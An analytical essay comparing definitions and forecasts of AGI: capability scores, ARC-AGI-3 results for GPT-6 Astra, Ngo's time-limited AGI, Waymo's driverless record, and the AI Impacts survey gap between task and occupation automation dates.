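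| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a dropped bottle | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in order | 2 | 4 |
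| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, without inventing facts elsewhere | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a text in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each domain score is itself a sum. GPT-5's 7 for on-the-spot reasoning consists of 2 points out of 2 for deduction, 2 out of 4 for induction, 2 out of 2 for working out what other people believe, 1 out of 1 for planning, and 0 out of 1 for inferring an unstated rule from feedback. The total is then:

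9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3 = 57

The total of 57 doesn't show that one of the domains was at zero. Hendrycks and colleagues warn of a more extreme case, in which a system scores 90% overall with full marks in every domain except memory storage, where it scores zero and so has a form of amnesia. A system with 9 out of 10 points in every domain would also score 90%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that adding up the domains lets strength in one compensate for the complete absence of another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten domain scores together and takes the tenth root, would give the system with amnesia 0% and the system with even scores 90%.

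Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that AGI requires 100%, which leaves no weak domain for a strong one to offset. They also recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. But if a forecaster chooses a lower threshold, strong domains can again hide a weak one. Nine of the ten domains can supply at most 90 points, so a system that scores 95% must have at least 5 of the 10 points in its weakest domain, while a system that scores 90% could have none. Metaculus avoids this by requiring a machine to pass every test in its bundle.

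Extrapolating the total score can also be misleading. The total rose by 30 points between the 2023 model and the 2025 one, or about 15 a year, and at that rate it would reach 100 in 2028. But none of the gain came from memory storage, memory retrieval or speed, and both models scored zero on memory storage. The date of AGI on this definition depends heavily on when someone gives AI a lasting memory, which the trend in the total does not help predict.

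People who build AI products work around a model's missing memory by including very long texts in its input, such as all of a company's code. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They think this one is expensive to run and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Someone who cares only about results could fairly answer that a workaround that remained effective for months would count as memory.

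The weights are a matter of judgement too. If memory storage counted for 20% and the other nine domains shared the remaining 80% equally, GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to about 51%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) accepts that the psychological theory had nothing to do with AI, but asks people to disclose the choices they made in adapting and weighting its tests. It also finds the definition unclear on whether an AI qualifies if it shows the abilities only when prompted. This matters for forecasts because a system that answers every question well might arrive years before one that acts capably by itself.

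### Skill at learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The measure accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how far the tasks differ from what it practised. If two programs start with the same knowledge and end up equally good at chess, one after a million games and the other after a thousand, the second is more intelligent by this measure because it needed less experience to gain the same skill. Chollet argues against measuring a set of skills, however large, because engineers who can supply unlimited practice can produce almost any skill without much intelligence.

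In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, which develops tests from this idea, defines AGI as a system that can learn every skill people can learn, just as efficiently as they do. ARC-AGI-3 tests this with simple turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. About 500 members of the public played the games before the launch. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it.

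Bouchard (2025) makes a similar argument in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* and gives AGI a probability below 1 in 1,000 by the end of 2032. The main example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's player of the strategy game StarCraft II, which reached the top league after 60,000 years of simulated play. Even on the absurd assumption that a human professional played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35, they would have only about 23 years of practice. AlphaStar therefore needed more than 2,500 times as much practice, not counting the human games it had studied first.

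Bouchard holds that general intelligence requires data efficiency, adaptability when circumstances change, and correct ideas that go beyond the training data. Bouchard also complains that AI systems are unreliable, failing at real tasks even when data is plentiful and the task hardly changes.

In November 2025, Bouchard asked why language models had not produced a single correct and novel idea in any academic field. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, as OpenAI mentions in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). This meets the novelty condition as Bouchard put it, but whether models meet the conditions on data and adaptation remains open.

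Bouchard argues that it matters how an AI acquires its skills, because the data for many skills doesn't exist. For example, there are almost no recordings of psychotherapy sessions, because of privacy, and few of closed-door negotiations. Most occupations also keep changing, so a skill that an AI can't update soon stops being useful. This argument is good as long as AI needs thousands of examples to learn each new thing. It is weaker if a model that was very expensive to train can then pick up new tasks quickly.

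Whether today's models learn as quickly as people depends on which experience is counted. Bouchard counts all of AlphaStar's simulated games. ARC Prize counts only the actions a model takes in a new game, not what it read in training. AI learns far more slowly than people by Bouchard's count, but it may already learn faster by ARC Prize's. People also come to a new game with years of experience and whatever abilities they inherited through evolution. ARC Prize tries to make the comparison fair by using games that require only very basic knowledge of the world.

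### Experts with a time limit

Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) defines a system as a "t-AGI" if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time t for the task. The time limit applies only to the humans.

| Time for the expert | What the AI would have to beat experts at |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Recognising objects, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
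| 1 minute | Answering questions about a short text, looking up facts |
| 1 hour | Exams, short articles, most tasks in white-collar jobs |
| 1 day | Negotiating a business deal, reviewing scientific papers |
| 1 month | Founding a startup, becoming proficient in a new field |
| 1 year | Basically everything |

If the tasks are the same at every level, and experts never do worse with more time, then a 1-month AGI is also a 1-day AGI, and the entailment rule puts the levels in order. However, Ngo's example tasks differ from level to level. An AI could conceivably be better than experts at month-long projects but worse at some quick judgements, in which case the order would be a prediction about AI rather than a matter of definition.

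This definition lets forecasters extrapolate a trend. Ngo judged the systems of 2023 to be 1-second AGIs and close to 1-minute ones. He guessed, by his own account very haphazardly, that t would grow tenfold every year and a half. At that rate, t would grow from one second to 10,000 seconds, his rough figure for a day, in six years. He therefore expected AI to work coherently over several days in six or seven years, around 2029 or 2030. One commenter expected growth to accelerate, because AIs that could do everything an expert does in half an hour would begin to automate AI research.

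Another commenter objected that tasks of the same length can be very different. He had once spent a month or two on the early design of a new kind of lidar (a sensor that measures distance with lasers), and had to invent his own concepts to do it. Summarising a 10,000-page book might also take a person a month, but he expected AI to manage that soon and thought language models would never be able to do the lidar work. Ngo replied that the lidar project was a 1-month task and would need a 1-month AGI. He also thought an expert who spent a month on a book would write a richer summary than the commenter assumed. But he agreed that his definition implies a prediction that AI will become able to do tasks of similar length closer together in time than one would otherwise expect. If that prediction is badly wrong, t is a poor guide to anything but the average task.

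### GPT-6 Astra as a test case

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, Axios ran the headline *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A reporter asked Greg Brockman whether the launch was a formal declaration of AGI. He answered that the term no longer had any bearing on OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a mission or a spiritual concept, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) ("GPT-6 is much more capable, but the industry still has no consensus on AGI"). Jensen Huang's announcement followed three days later. Within hours, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*.

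AGI Society responded by comparing Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed since Turing. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Some of the tests had no Astra result. For Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test of whether a machine can create something its designers can't explain, AGI Society had only evidence from earlier GPT models.

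AGI Society also points out that the abilities have to belong to one system. A company could have every ability on a list spread over several models without having an AGI. That same week OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced it, and Astra only formalised and checked it.

Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard harness (the software around the model) and 99.9% with an adapter for OpenAI's models. The standard harness is the same for every company and lets a model carry notes of its choosing from one request to the next. The adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and compresses long histories. With the adapter, Astra was more than three times as fast and used about half as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) on games it could solve with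 either setup. Its score with the standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed, while its score with the adapter never fell below 96.7%.

Astra's score depends on whether the harness counts as part of the system. The Next Web treats the two as separate in its headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, because companies often don't disclose the parts and people don't use the model on its own. They admit that this is a little like deciding that someone has become more intelligent by picking up a calculator. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. The adapter does seem to make the comparison with people fairer, since people don't lose their train of thought after every move. But it doesn't provide the lasting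 memory that Hendrycks and colleagues require. Astra invented a compact notation for tracking the games, but Huxiu notes that it discarded the notation afterwards and couldn't build on it in later tasks.

With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% earlier in 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient learners than AI, but now says that Astra has surpassed human parity on learning efficiency. It doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike the real world.

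Astra's place on Ngo's scale depends on how reliable it has to be. Huxiu reports that it could work independently for 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80%. That tenfold difference in t is a year and a half of progress at the rate Ngo guessed.

| Definition | Had Astra met it in September 2026? |
|---|---|
| Emerging AGI (DeepMind) | Yes, as ChatGPT had in 2023 |
| Competent AGI (DeepMind) | Undecided, for lack of an agreed task list and pass mark |
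| 100% AGI score (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Not shown; the headline results don't test lasting memory |
| Human efficiency on ARC-AGI-3 | Yes, with the adapter |
| Any human skill, learned as efficiently (ARC Prize) | Not shown outside the games |
| Bouchard's conditions | Novelty yes; data efficiency and adaptability only within the games; reliability doubtful |
| 1-hour AGI (Ngo) | Possibly, if 80% reliability is enough and the result holds for most cognitive tasks |
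| 1-month AGI (Ngo) | No, on Huxiu's figures |

Forrester, a consultancy, thinks AGI has arrived in a barely competent form and accuses independent experts of moving the goalposts. Its example is Marcus, who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* but answered Huang with a different test, a list of ten tasks he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. They agreed that an AI able to do at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Forrester considers several of the tasks closer to superintelligence than to AGI. It is right that a critic who changes tests after a result is hard to satisfy, but the change made little difference here because Astra's headline results didn't establish a 100% score on Marcus's earlier definition either.

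## Whether either kind of AGI implies the other

The entailment rule can order two forecasts only once someone has established which definition entails the other. Whether a work-based definition entails an ability-based one, or the reverse, is a matter of argument. Bouchard (2025), in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, argues that only AGI in a demanding sense, a system that learns and adapts at least as well as people do, could plausibly automate all human labour. If that is true, anyone who shares Bouchard's probability of less than 0.1% for such a system by 2032 must also give full automation by then less than 0.1%; otherwise, they could consistently give it 20%.

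### The novelty argument

Bouchard's case for going from jobs to general intelligence has three premises:

1. All real work brings situations that the worker has not met before.
2. Handling new situations well requires learning from very few examples, as people do.
3. A system that can learn this way in every occupation has general intelligence.

The premise that work is full of novelty is well supported. Journalists, scientists and philosophers deal in new ideas, and even taxi drivers meet situations on the road that their instructors never mentioned. Bouchard also uses the example of AlphaStar, an AI that plays StarCraft II. AlphaStar would have the advantage in a best-of-five match played in one sitting, but a human professional would have it over a hundred games in a month, with time to study AlphaStar's habits and find ways to beat them. Some top players suspect that this is why AlphaStar's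 win rate eventually levelled off, though the evidence is anecdotal. Most jobs are more like the month of games.

Two commenters on the 2025 post disputed the premise about learning. Nuño Sempere wrote that the bar was too high, because "you can automate all human labour with less data efficiency". The other argued that an AI perhaps 100 times faster and 1,000 times cheaper than a person could be worse at many things and still replace human labour, just as aeroplanes don't need to flap their wings to fly. The commenter's example was that such an AI could reread every clinical trial ever published and rank the treatments for each disease by cost and benefit, which no doctor has time to do.

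A system doesn't have to learn efficiently if it can get enough practice. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's 3,000 driverless taxis cover more than four million miles a week. At AlphaStar's ratio of 2,500 to 1, driving software would need 30 million miles to learn what a person learns in a year of driving 12,000 miles. The fleet would cover those 30 million miles in under eight weeks, and every car could then use the result. The ratio for a computer game may not hold for driving.

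Some jobs offer less practice than that. Psychotherapy leaves few recordings, and a new occupation starts with none. Sempere's reply is therefore less convincing for work that is rare, private or new than for work that many people do in similar ways.

A machine can also handle novelty without learning, either by staying in familiar surroundings or by asking a person for help. Both methods leave some of the work to people, so neither gives full automation. Driverless taxis use both, which makes them a useful test case.

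### Driverless cars as a test

A commenter on Bouchard's post argued that existing systems were already far safer than human drivers, and that Waymo was automating a significant amount of labour without AGI. Bouchard replied that safety is only part of competence, since a parked car is perfectly safe. Bouchard added that Waymo made the problem easier by restricting its cars to mapped areas (geofencing), using remote human helpers, and having engineers handle special cases for particular places.

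The safety record has become much stronger since then. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with human driving in the same four cities. It found that the cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). In Austin the rate was 4% higher, but the sample was small. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cautions that during the study period Waymo ran no driverless cars on freeways, which account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. It adds that the cars often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to be injured. Empty cars could help explain a low injury rate, but not why there were so few crashes.

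Waymo itself reports 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark over 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Bouchard had worried that such comparisons compare a car on easy streets with people driving everywhere. Waymo largely addresses that concern for city streets by leaving freeways out of the benchmark and giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

Waymo's robotaxis are still restricted to set areas. Until 21 November 2025, the company's permit in Northern California covered only the San Francisco Peninsula and San Jose, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. The state then approved a larger area that includes San Diego and Sacramento. Waymo's cars are at Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation, meaning that they do all the driving under certain conditions. Level 5 cars could drive under all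 conditions, but IIHS states that none exist yet.

Waymo's staffing makes it hard to believe that remote helpers do the ordinary driving, though Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving until 2022, said in 2025 that companies had not really removed the driver but had moved the person out of sight. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 helpers on duty for its 3,000 cars. If each helper deals with one car at a time, at most 2.3% of the fleet can be receiving help at once, or under 5% of the cars on the road if only half are in use. Waymo says that the helpers give advice only when the software asks for it, and that the software can reject the advice.

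The helpers may matter much more in the rare situations that the novelty argument is about. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, states that all seven companies the office questioned refused to disclose how often helpers intervene. One of them, the self-driving truck developer Aurora, told the office that a person's judgement might be needed for an unusual road closure, for example. People can get these situations wrong too. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote helper gave the car incorrect information.

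Waymo has had its worst trouble on freeways, where it began carrying passengers in November 2025. In June 2026 it recalled 3,871 cars because they might drive at speed into lanes closed for construction. According to the recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, the software wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts this as the fleet's sixth recall. Earlier ones concerned flooded roads, stopped school buses, and obstacles such as chains and gates.

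Waymo made changes and gradually resumed freeway service from late July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame. Separately, in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Waymo still provides more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

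If Bouchard's argument is right, we should expect failures of roughly this kind, in irregular situations that call for judgement. The first incidents behind the recall happened in April, and the problem remained seven months later. A person who had driven into one closed lane would probably learn faster. But roadworks are routine in driving, with plenty of examples to learn from, so the cause may be ordinary software faults. A fleet that drives four million miles a week will also have more incidents than any one person, even if its rate per mile is low.

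Waymo's record counts heavily against the idea that most of a taxi driver's work requires human-like learning, but it doesn't settle whether the whole job does. Waymo's failures can't show that only a general intelligence would succeed, because a better system that still isn't general might also succeed. The novelty argument may still hold for the last few per cent of the job, and whether a system meets a strict job-based definition of AGI depends on that part.

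A forecaster who finds the argument persuasive but not certain can still put a ceiling on the probability of full automation:

P(all work automated) ≤ P(AGI in Bouchard's sense) + P(the novelty argument is wrong)

If an AI automates all work, either it is general in Bouchard's sense or the argument that it must be is wrong. The probability of full automation is therefore at most the probability of AGI plus the probability that the argument is wrong. If these are 0.1% and 5%, the limit is 5.1%, almost all of it from doubt about the argument. So Bouchard's very low probability for AGI implies a similarly low probability of full automation only for someone who is almost certain that the argument is right.

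### One job, most jobs, every job

The more kinds of work a definition of AGI includes, the stronger the case that a system meeting it has general capability. Being able to do a single job is almost no evidence of generality. Machines took over the work of Turing's human computers with arithmetic alone, and software that drives a taxi can't write a letter.

Being able to do most jobs would be better evidence of general capability than being able to do one, but if an AI could do 90% of occupations, those might be the ones that change least. The remaining 10% could include research, diplomacy and psychotherapy, where new situations are common and data is scarce. A system could therefore meet a definition with a threshold below 100% without being able to do the jobs that would test its generality.

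AI could do every job that exists today without any single program being general. Nilsson's employment test allows a thousand separate programs to do one job each, and engineers might have trained each program at great expense, on far more examples than a person would need. But one of the thousand jobs is AI research, which includes building programs for new tasks. The collection as a whole could therefore extend itself to new work, even if no single program in it could.

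The case that an AI able to do human jobs must also be generally capable is strongest if those jobs include ones that don't exist yet. Such jobs matter for long-range forecasts because new professions keep appearing. Nobody can train a system in advance for an occupation nobody has thought of, so a single system that takes up each new occupation as it appears must be able to learn new kinds of work, which makes it general on most accounts.

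Even then, the system might not learn from as few examples as a person does. It could practise a new job millions of times in simulation overnight and be ready the next morning. Human-level data efficiency follows only if the definition also requires the AI to become competent from the same experience a person would get.

### From generality to jobs

A well-educated adult has all the mental abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues test but can't take out an appendix, so an AI could score 100% on their definition without being able to do the job of a surgeon or a tax adviser. Training would close some of the gap, but many well-educated adults could never become research mathematicians no matter how long they trained. An AI that met ARC Prize's more demanding definition, however, could learn the skills of any profession, given the same training as the people in it.

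A generally capable AI might still lack the context that a particular job requires. New employees with all the right skills are of limited use on their first day because they don't know who has to approve a purchase or which spreadsheets are unreliable. They learn this in meetings and over lunch. An AI could learn it only if the employer gave it access to the same conversations and it remembered them. In the 2025 debate, Bouchard proposes a very hard version of the Turing test, in which an AI works as a remote employee for three months, using email and Slack, without colleagues realising that it isn't human. An AI that passed would have shown that it had broad abilities and could hold at least one job.

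Physical work requires a body as well as a mind. An AI could know exactly how to replace a boiler but lack the hands to do it. Morris and colleagues exclude physical tasks from their levels, so even a Superhuman AGI on their grid might be unable to do a plumber's job. It could perhaps design the robot it needed, but the robot would be a separate machine that someone had to build.

Even for desk work, a general system could meet a capability definition of AGI but fail a job definition because of its cost. If it cost ten times as much as a human bookkeeper, for example, it would fail LEAP's cost limit.

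Employers and customers may also hold a machine to a higher standard than a person. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that human drivers are a reasonable starting point for judging robotaxis, but that robotaxis have "gotta be magnitudes safer" to expand. If he is right, an AI that only matches a competent professional could go years without being used for work it can do.

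Licensing can keep a capable machine out of a job as well. Where the law requires a licensed person to sign a prescription or represent a client in court, passing the exams doesn't make an AI eligible. But some legal restrictions partly reflect what the machine can do. California's freeway ban, for example, will last until Waymo shows that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles.

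People also want some work to be done by a person. Computers have played chess better than any human for decades, and people still follow human champions. A bereaved family may want a priest at the funeral even if an AI could write a better sermon. If being human is part of a job, no AI can do it, so a definition that requires AI to do every job can never be met. Definitions can avoid this by judging only the results of the work or by leaving such jobs out.

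Trust, licensing and customers' preferences mostly affect whether employers use an AI, so they matter little to a definition based only on what a machine could do. Physical work and cost matter only if the definition includes them, while training and context matter under every version. The case that general capability implies the ability to do human jobs weakens as the definition covers more work, because a general system is much more likely to manage one ordinary desk job than every job in the economy.

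In the table, "disputed" means that the order depends on whether the novelty argument is right.

| If an AI meets this definition | does it also meet this one? | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can do one stated job | General capability | Does not entail | A narrow skill may be enough, as it was for human computers |
| Can do most present jobs | General capability | Does not entail | The jobs left out may be those with the most novelty |
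| Can do every present job | Learns from as few examples as people | Disputed | Large amounts of cheap practice might replace efficient learning |
| One system can take up every job, including future ones | Can learn new kinds of work | Entails | Nobody can train it in advance for a job that doesn't exist |
| Has the abilities of a well-educated adult | Can do one stated skilled job | Does not entail | It may lack the training or the talent |
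| Can learn any human skill as efficiently as people | Can do every desk job, judged by results, with the same training and information and no cost limit | Entails | Desk jobs consist of skills that people can learn |
| Can learn any human mental skill as efficiently as people | Can do every paid job | Does not entail | Physical work also needs a suitable body |
| Can do every job | Employers use it for every job | Does not entail | Cost, trust, law or customers may prevent it |

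## The survey in which "tasks" and "occupations" gave dates 69 years apart

Under the entailment rule, a forecaster can't consistently expect a demanding milestone before an easier one that it includes. In three surveys by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, AI researchers collectively appear to have expected the more demanding milestone to come first.

AI Impacts ran the largest of the three surveys in October 2023, writing to everyone it could reach who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals the year before. Of about 18,500 people with working email addresses, 2,778 (15%) took part. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which appeared in a journal in October 2025. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, ran another round in 2024, but she describes its results as "coming soon" in AI Impacts'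 *FAQ*, also from October 2025, so the figures here are from 2016, 2022 and 2023.

### The two questions

Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to outperform people at everything, and worded the question in two ways. One version was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other was about full automation of labour (FAOL), which arrives when all occupations are fully automatable. An occupation is fully automatable when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply" than people, so FAOL requires that, whatever the occupation, machines "could be built" that would do the work to a higher standard and at a lower cost.

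In both versions, respondents had to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Both also included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Under the survey's definition, every occupation could therefore be fully automatable while people still held all the jobs. The RAND report by Sarma and colleagues mistakenly describes FAOL as requiring deployment.

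The survey software assigned respondents to questions at random. Grace and colleagues analysed 1,714 answers about HLMI and 774 about FAOL, from different people. Before the main question, the HLMI group had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The FAOL group received no such instruction, but first forecast when four occupations would become fully automatable: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become fully automatable, and forecast when that would happen.

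### The results

In 2023 the combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. It gave FAOL a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. The preprint of the paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), includes the dates from all three surveys:

| Survey | HLMI, 10% | HLMI, 50% | FAOL, 10% | FAOL, 50% | Gap between the 50% dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 | 77 years |
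| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 | 69 years |

(The journal version gives 2136 instead of 2138 for FAOL in 2016.)

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the even-odds date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. The 69-year gap between the dates for tasks and occupations was about five times as large as that shift.

The order of the two dates is illogical, for the following reason:

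1. Every occupation consists of tasks, provided that deciding what to do next and coordinating the work also count as tasks.
2. HLMI means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people.
3. Once HLMI exists, machines can therefore do every part of every occupation better and more cheaply, which is FAOL.

HLMI therefore entails FAOL, so the date for FAOL should be the same or earlier. The wording of FAOL should make it earlier, because it requires only that the machines "could be built" and covers only paid work, whereas "every task" might include unpaid tasks.

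Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Using the original method, he finds that the forecast for FAOL reaches 20% in 2051, when the forecast for HLMI is already above 50%. If HLMI entails FAOL, the probability that machines can do every occupation but not every task would be the FAOL forecast minus the HLMI forecast, which is minus 30% or lower.

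Someone could avoid the contradiction by rejecting the first step. If a "task" is a short assignment that someone else has specified, a machine might do every task and still be unable to hold a job, for the same reasons that the Remote Labor Index is an incomplete test of employment. Grace and colleagues accept in the preprint that how tasks relate to occupations is debatable. But if "task" is defined that narrowly, HLMI is a much weaker milestone than its name suggests, and people who quote 2047 as the date for human-level AI are quoting the wrong figure.

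### Possible explanations

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. They and others have suggested several explanations, which the survey's other answers help to test.

No respondent saw both questions, so none contradicted themselves. But the questions were assigned at random, so the two groups should have had similar opinions, and chance is a poor explanation for a gap of more than 60 years that appeared in all three surveys. The gap also appears in the raw answers, where the median probability within 20 years was 30% for every task and 2% for every occupation. If the same people had answered both questions, many would probably have noticed the conflict and changed one of their answers.

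*The FAOL group allowed for disasters.* Only the HLMI group had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. If both groups expected the same progress under that assumption, the FAOL group's 20% for 2051 would have to be at least 50% multiplied by the chance of no disruption. That chance could then be no more than 40%, so the FAOL group would have to think a major disruption of science by 2051 at least 60% likely. This is hard to believe when the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of HLMI would be extremely bad, though a war or an economic collapse could also disrupt science.

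Confusing feasibility with adoption may have added some years to the FAOL forecasts, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap. When Grace and colleagues tested the questions on volunteers, they got the impression that some people might read FAOL as requiring employers to use the machines, despite the instruction. American factories took two to four decades to benefit from electricity, though, and the gap here is 69 years. The FAOL group also gave early dates for some single occupations under the same definition. In Adamczewski's analysis, the median respondent asked about 2043 gave a 50% chance that retail sales would be fully automatable by then. People who had confused feasibility with adoption would presumably have given a lower chance for retail sales too.

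Physical work probably doesn't explain the gap, even if "occupation" made respondents think of plumbers and nurses while "task" made them think of something done at a computer. They expected AI to be able to install the wiring in a new house by about 2040, which is before their date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 76 years before their date for full automation of labor (FAOL). When they named occupations they expected to be among the last automated, the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by science (77), healthcare (56), management (49), and arts, entertainment and sport (39).

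*People asked about an occupation can think first of its hardest part.* A "task" sounds like something with a clear end, and a person asked about every task may think of a few typical ones. A person asked about surgeons is more likely to think of an operation that goes wrong. The FAOL group had just named an occupation they expected to resist automation for longest, and many probably still had it in mind when they gave a date for all occupations, while the HLMI group had no such reminder. The AI researchers mostly named jobs close to their own, perhaps because people know the difficulties of their own work best.

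*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a survey from October 2026. In it, 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of US workers expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. These answers are consistent, because an AI could make a great discovery without being able to run a restaurant. But they suggest that people set a high bar for jobs they know in detail.

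### Support theory

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler developed a theory in 1994 that would explain why thinking about particular jobs makes a difference. According to their support theory, people judge the probability of a description, not of the event behind it, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. A person weighs the evidence that comes to mind for a hypothesis (its "support", s) against the evidence that comes to mind for the alternative:

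judged P(A) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(not A))

Breaking a category down into examples, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking, usually makes people judge it more likely because it reminds them of cases they would have overlooked. For instance, when people separately estimate the shares of deaths from heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, their figures tend to add up to more than the single figure other people give for "natural causes".

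FAOL requires every occupation to be automatable, so the preliminary questions about surgeons, AI researchers and the last occupation to be automated unpacked the ways in which it could fail to arrive. Unpacking makes a category seem more probable, so these questions would have made FAOL seem further away.

Suppose a respondent starts with 5 units of support for "all occupations by 2060" and 5 for "not all", which gives 50%. Thinking about surgeons and AI researchers then raises the support for "not all" to 15. The judged probability falls to 5 / (5 + 15), or 25%, although the respondent has learned nothing new about AI.

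Support theory therefore predicts the direction of the gap, but not its size of 69 years. Grace and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that thinking through specific examples might have shifted people's expectations. They could test this by asking half of the FAOL group the main question before the individual occupations. Until someone does, the most plausible account is that the prompts and the word "occupation" both made people think of hard cases, and that misreadings about adoption and physical work added to the effect.

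The later date isn't necessarily the better one. The FAOL group thought about specifics, which is usually a good habit in forecasting, but only about jobs that machines might fail to do. Nobody asked the group to list ways AI might learn to do those jobs.

### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

The survey included a second experiment on wording. Half the respondents received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and said how many years it would take to reach each. The other half received three periods and gave the probability that the milestone would be feasible within each. Adamczewski lists the median raw answers:

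| | Years until 10% | Years until 50% | Years until 90% | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 20 years | Chance within the longest period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task (HLMI) | 5 | 20 | 50 | 10% | 30% | 50% (40 years) |
| Every occupation (FAOL) | 40 | 70 | 100 | 0% | 2% | 10% (50 years) |

People who had to name a year for a 50% chance of HLMI typically chose one 20 years away. People who had to give a probability for 20 years typically said 30%, and they reached 50% only at 40 years. After Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers, the date for a 50% chance was 17 years away for the first group and 34 for the second, or about 2040 and 2057. The same effect had appeared in 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they weight them equally, and 2047 is a compromise between the two.

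Part of the reason may be that asking when an event will be 90% likely presupposes that it will be that likely one day. Anyone who doubts this has to write "never", whereas someone asked for the chance within 50 years can easily give a low number.

The two wording effects are separate and can add up. People given fixed probabilities and asked about tasks had a median answer of 20 years, while people given fixed years and asked about occupations had a median probability of only 10% after 50 years. Someone could therefore support an early or a late date by choosing which group to quote.

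### How the answers become one date

The 69-year gap depends partly on how Grace and colleagues processed the answers. Among people who received fixed probabilities, the median raw answers for a 50% chance were 20 years for tasks and 70 years for occupations, a gap of 50 years.

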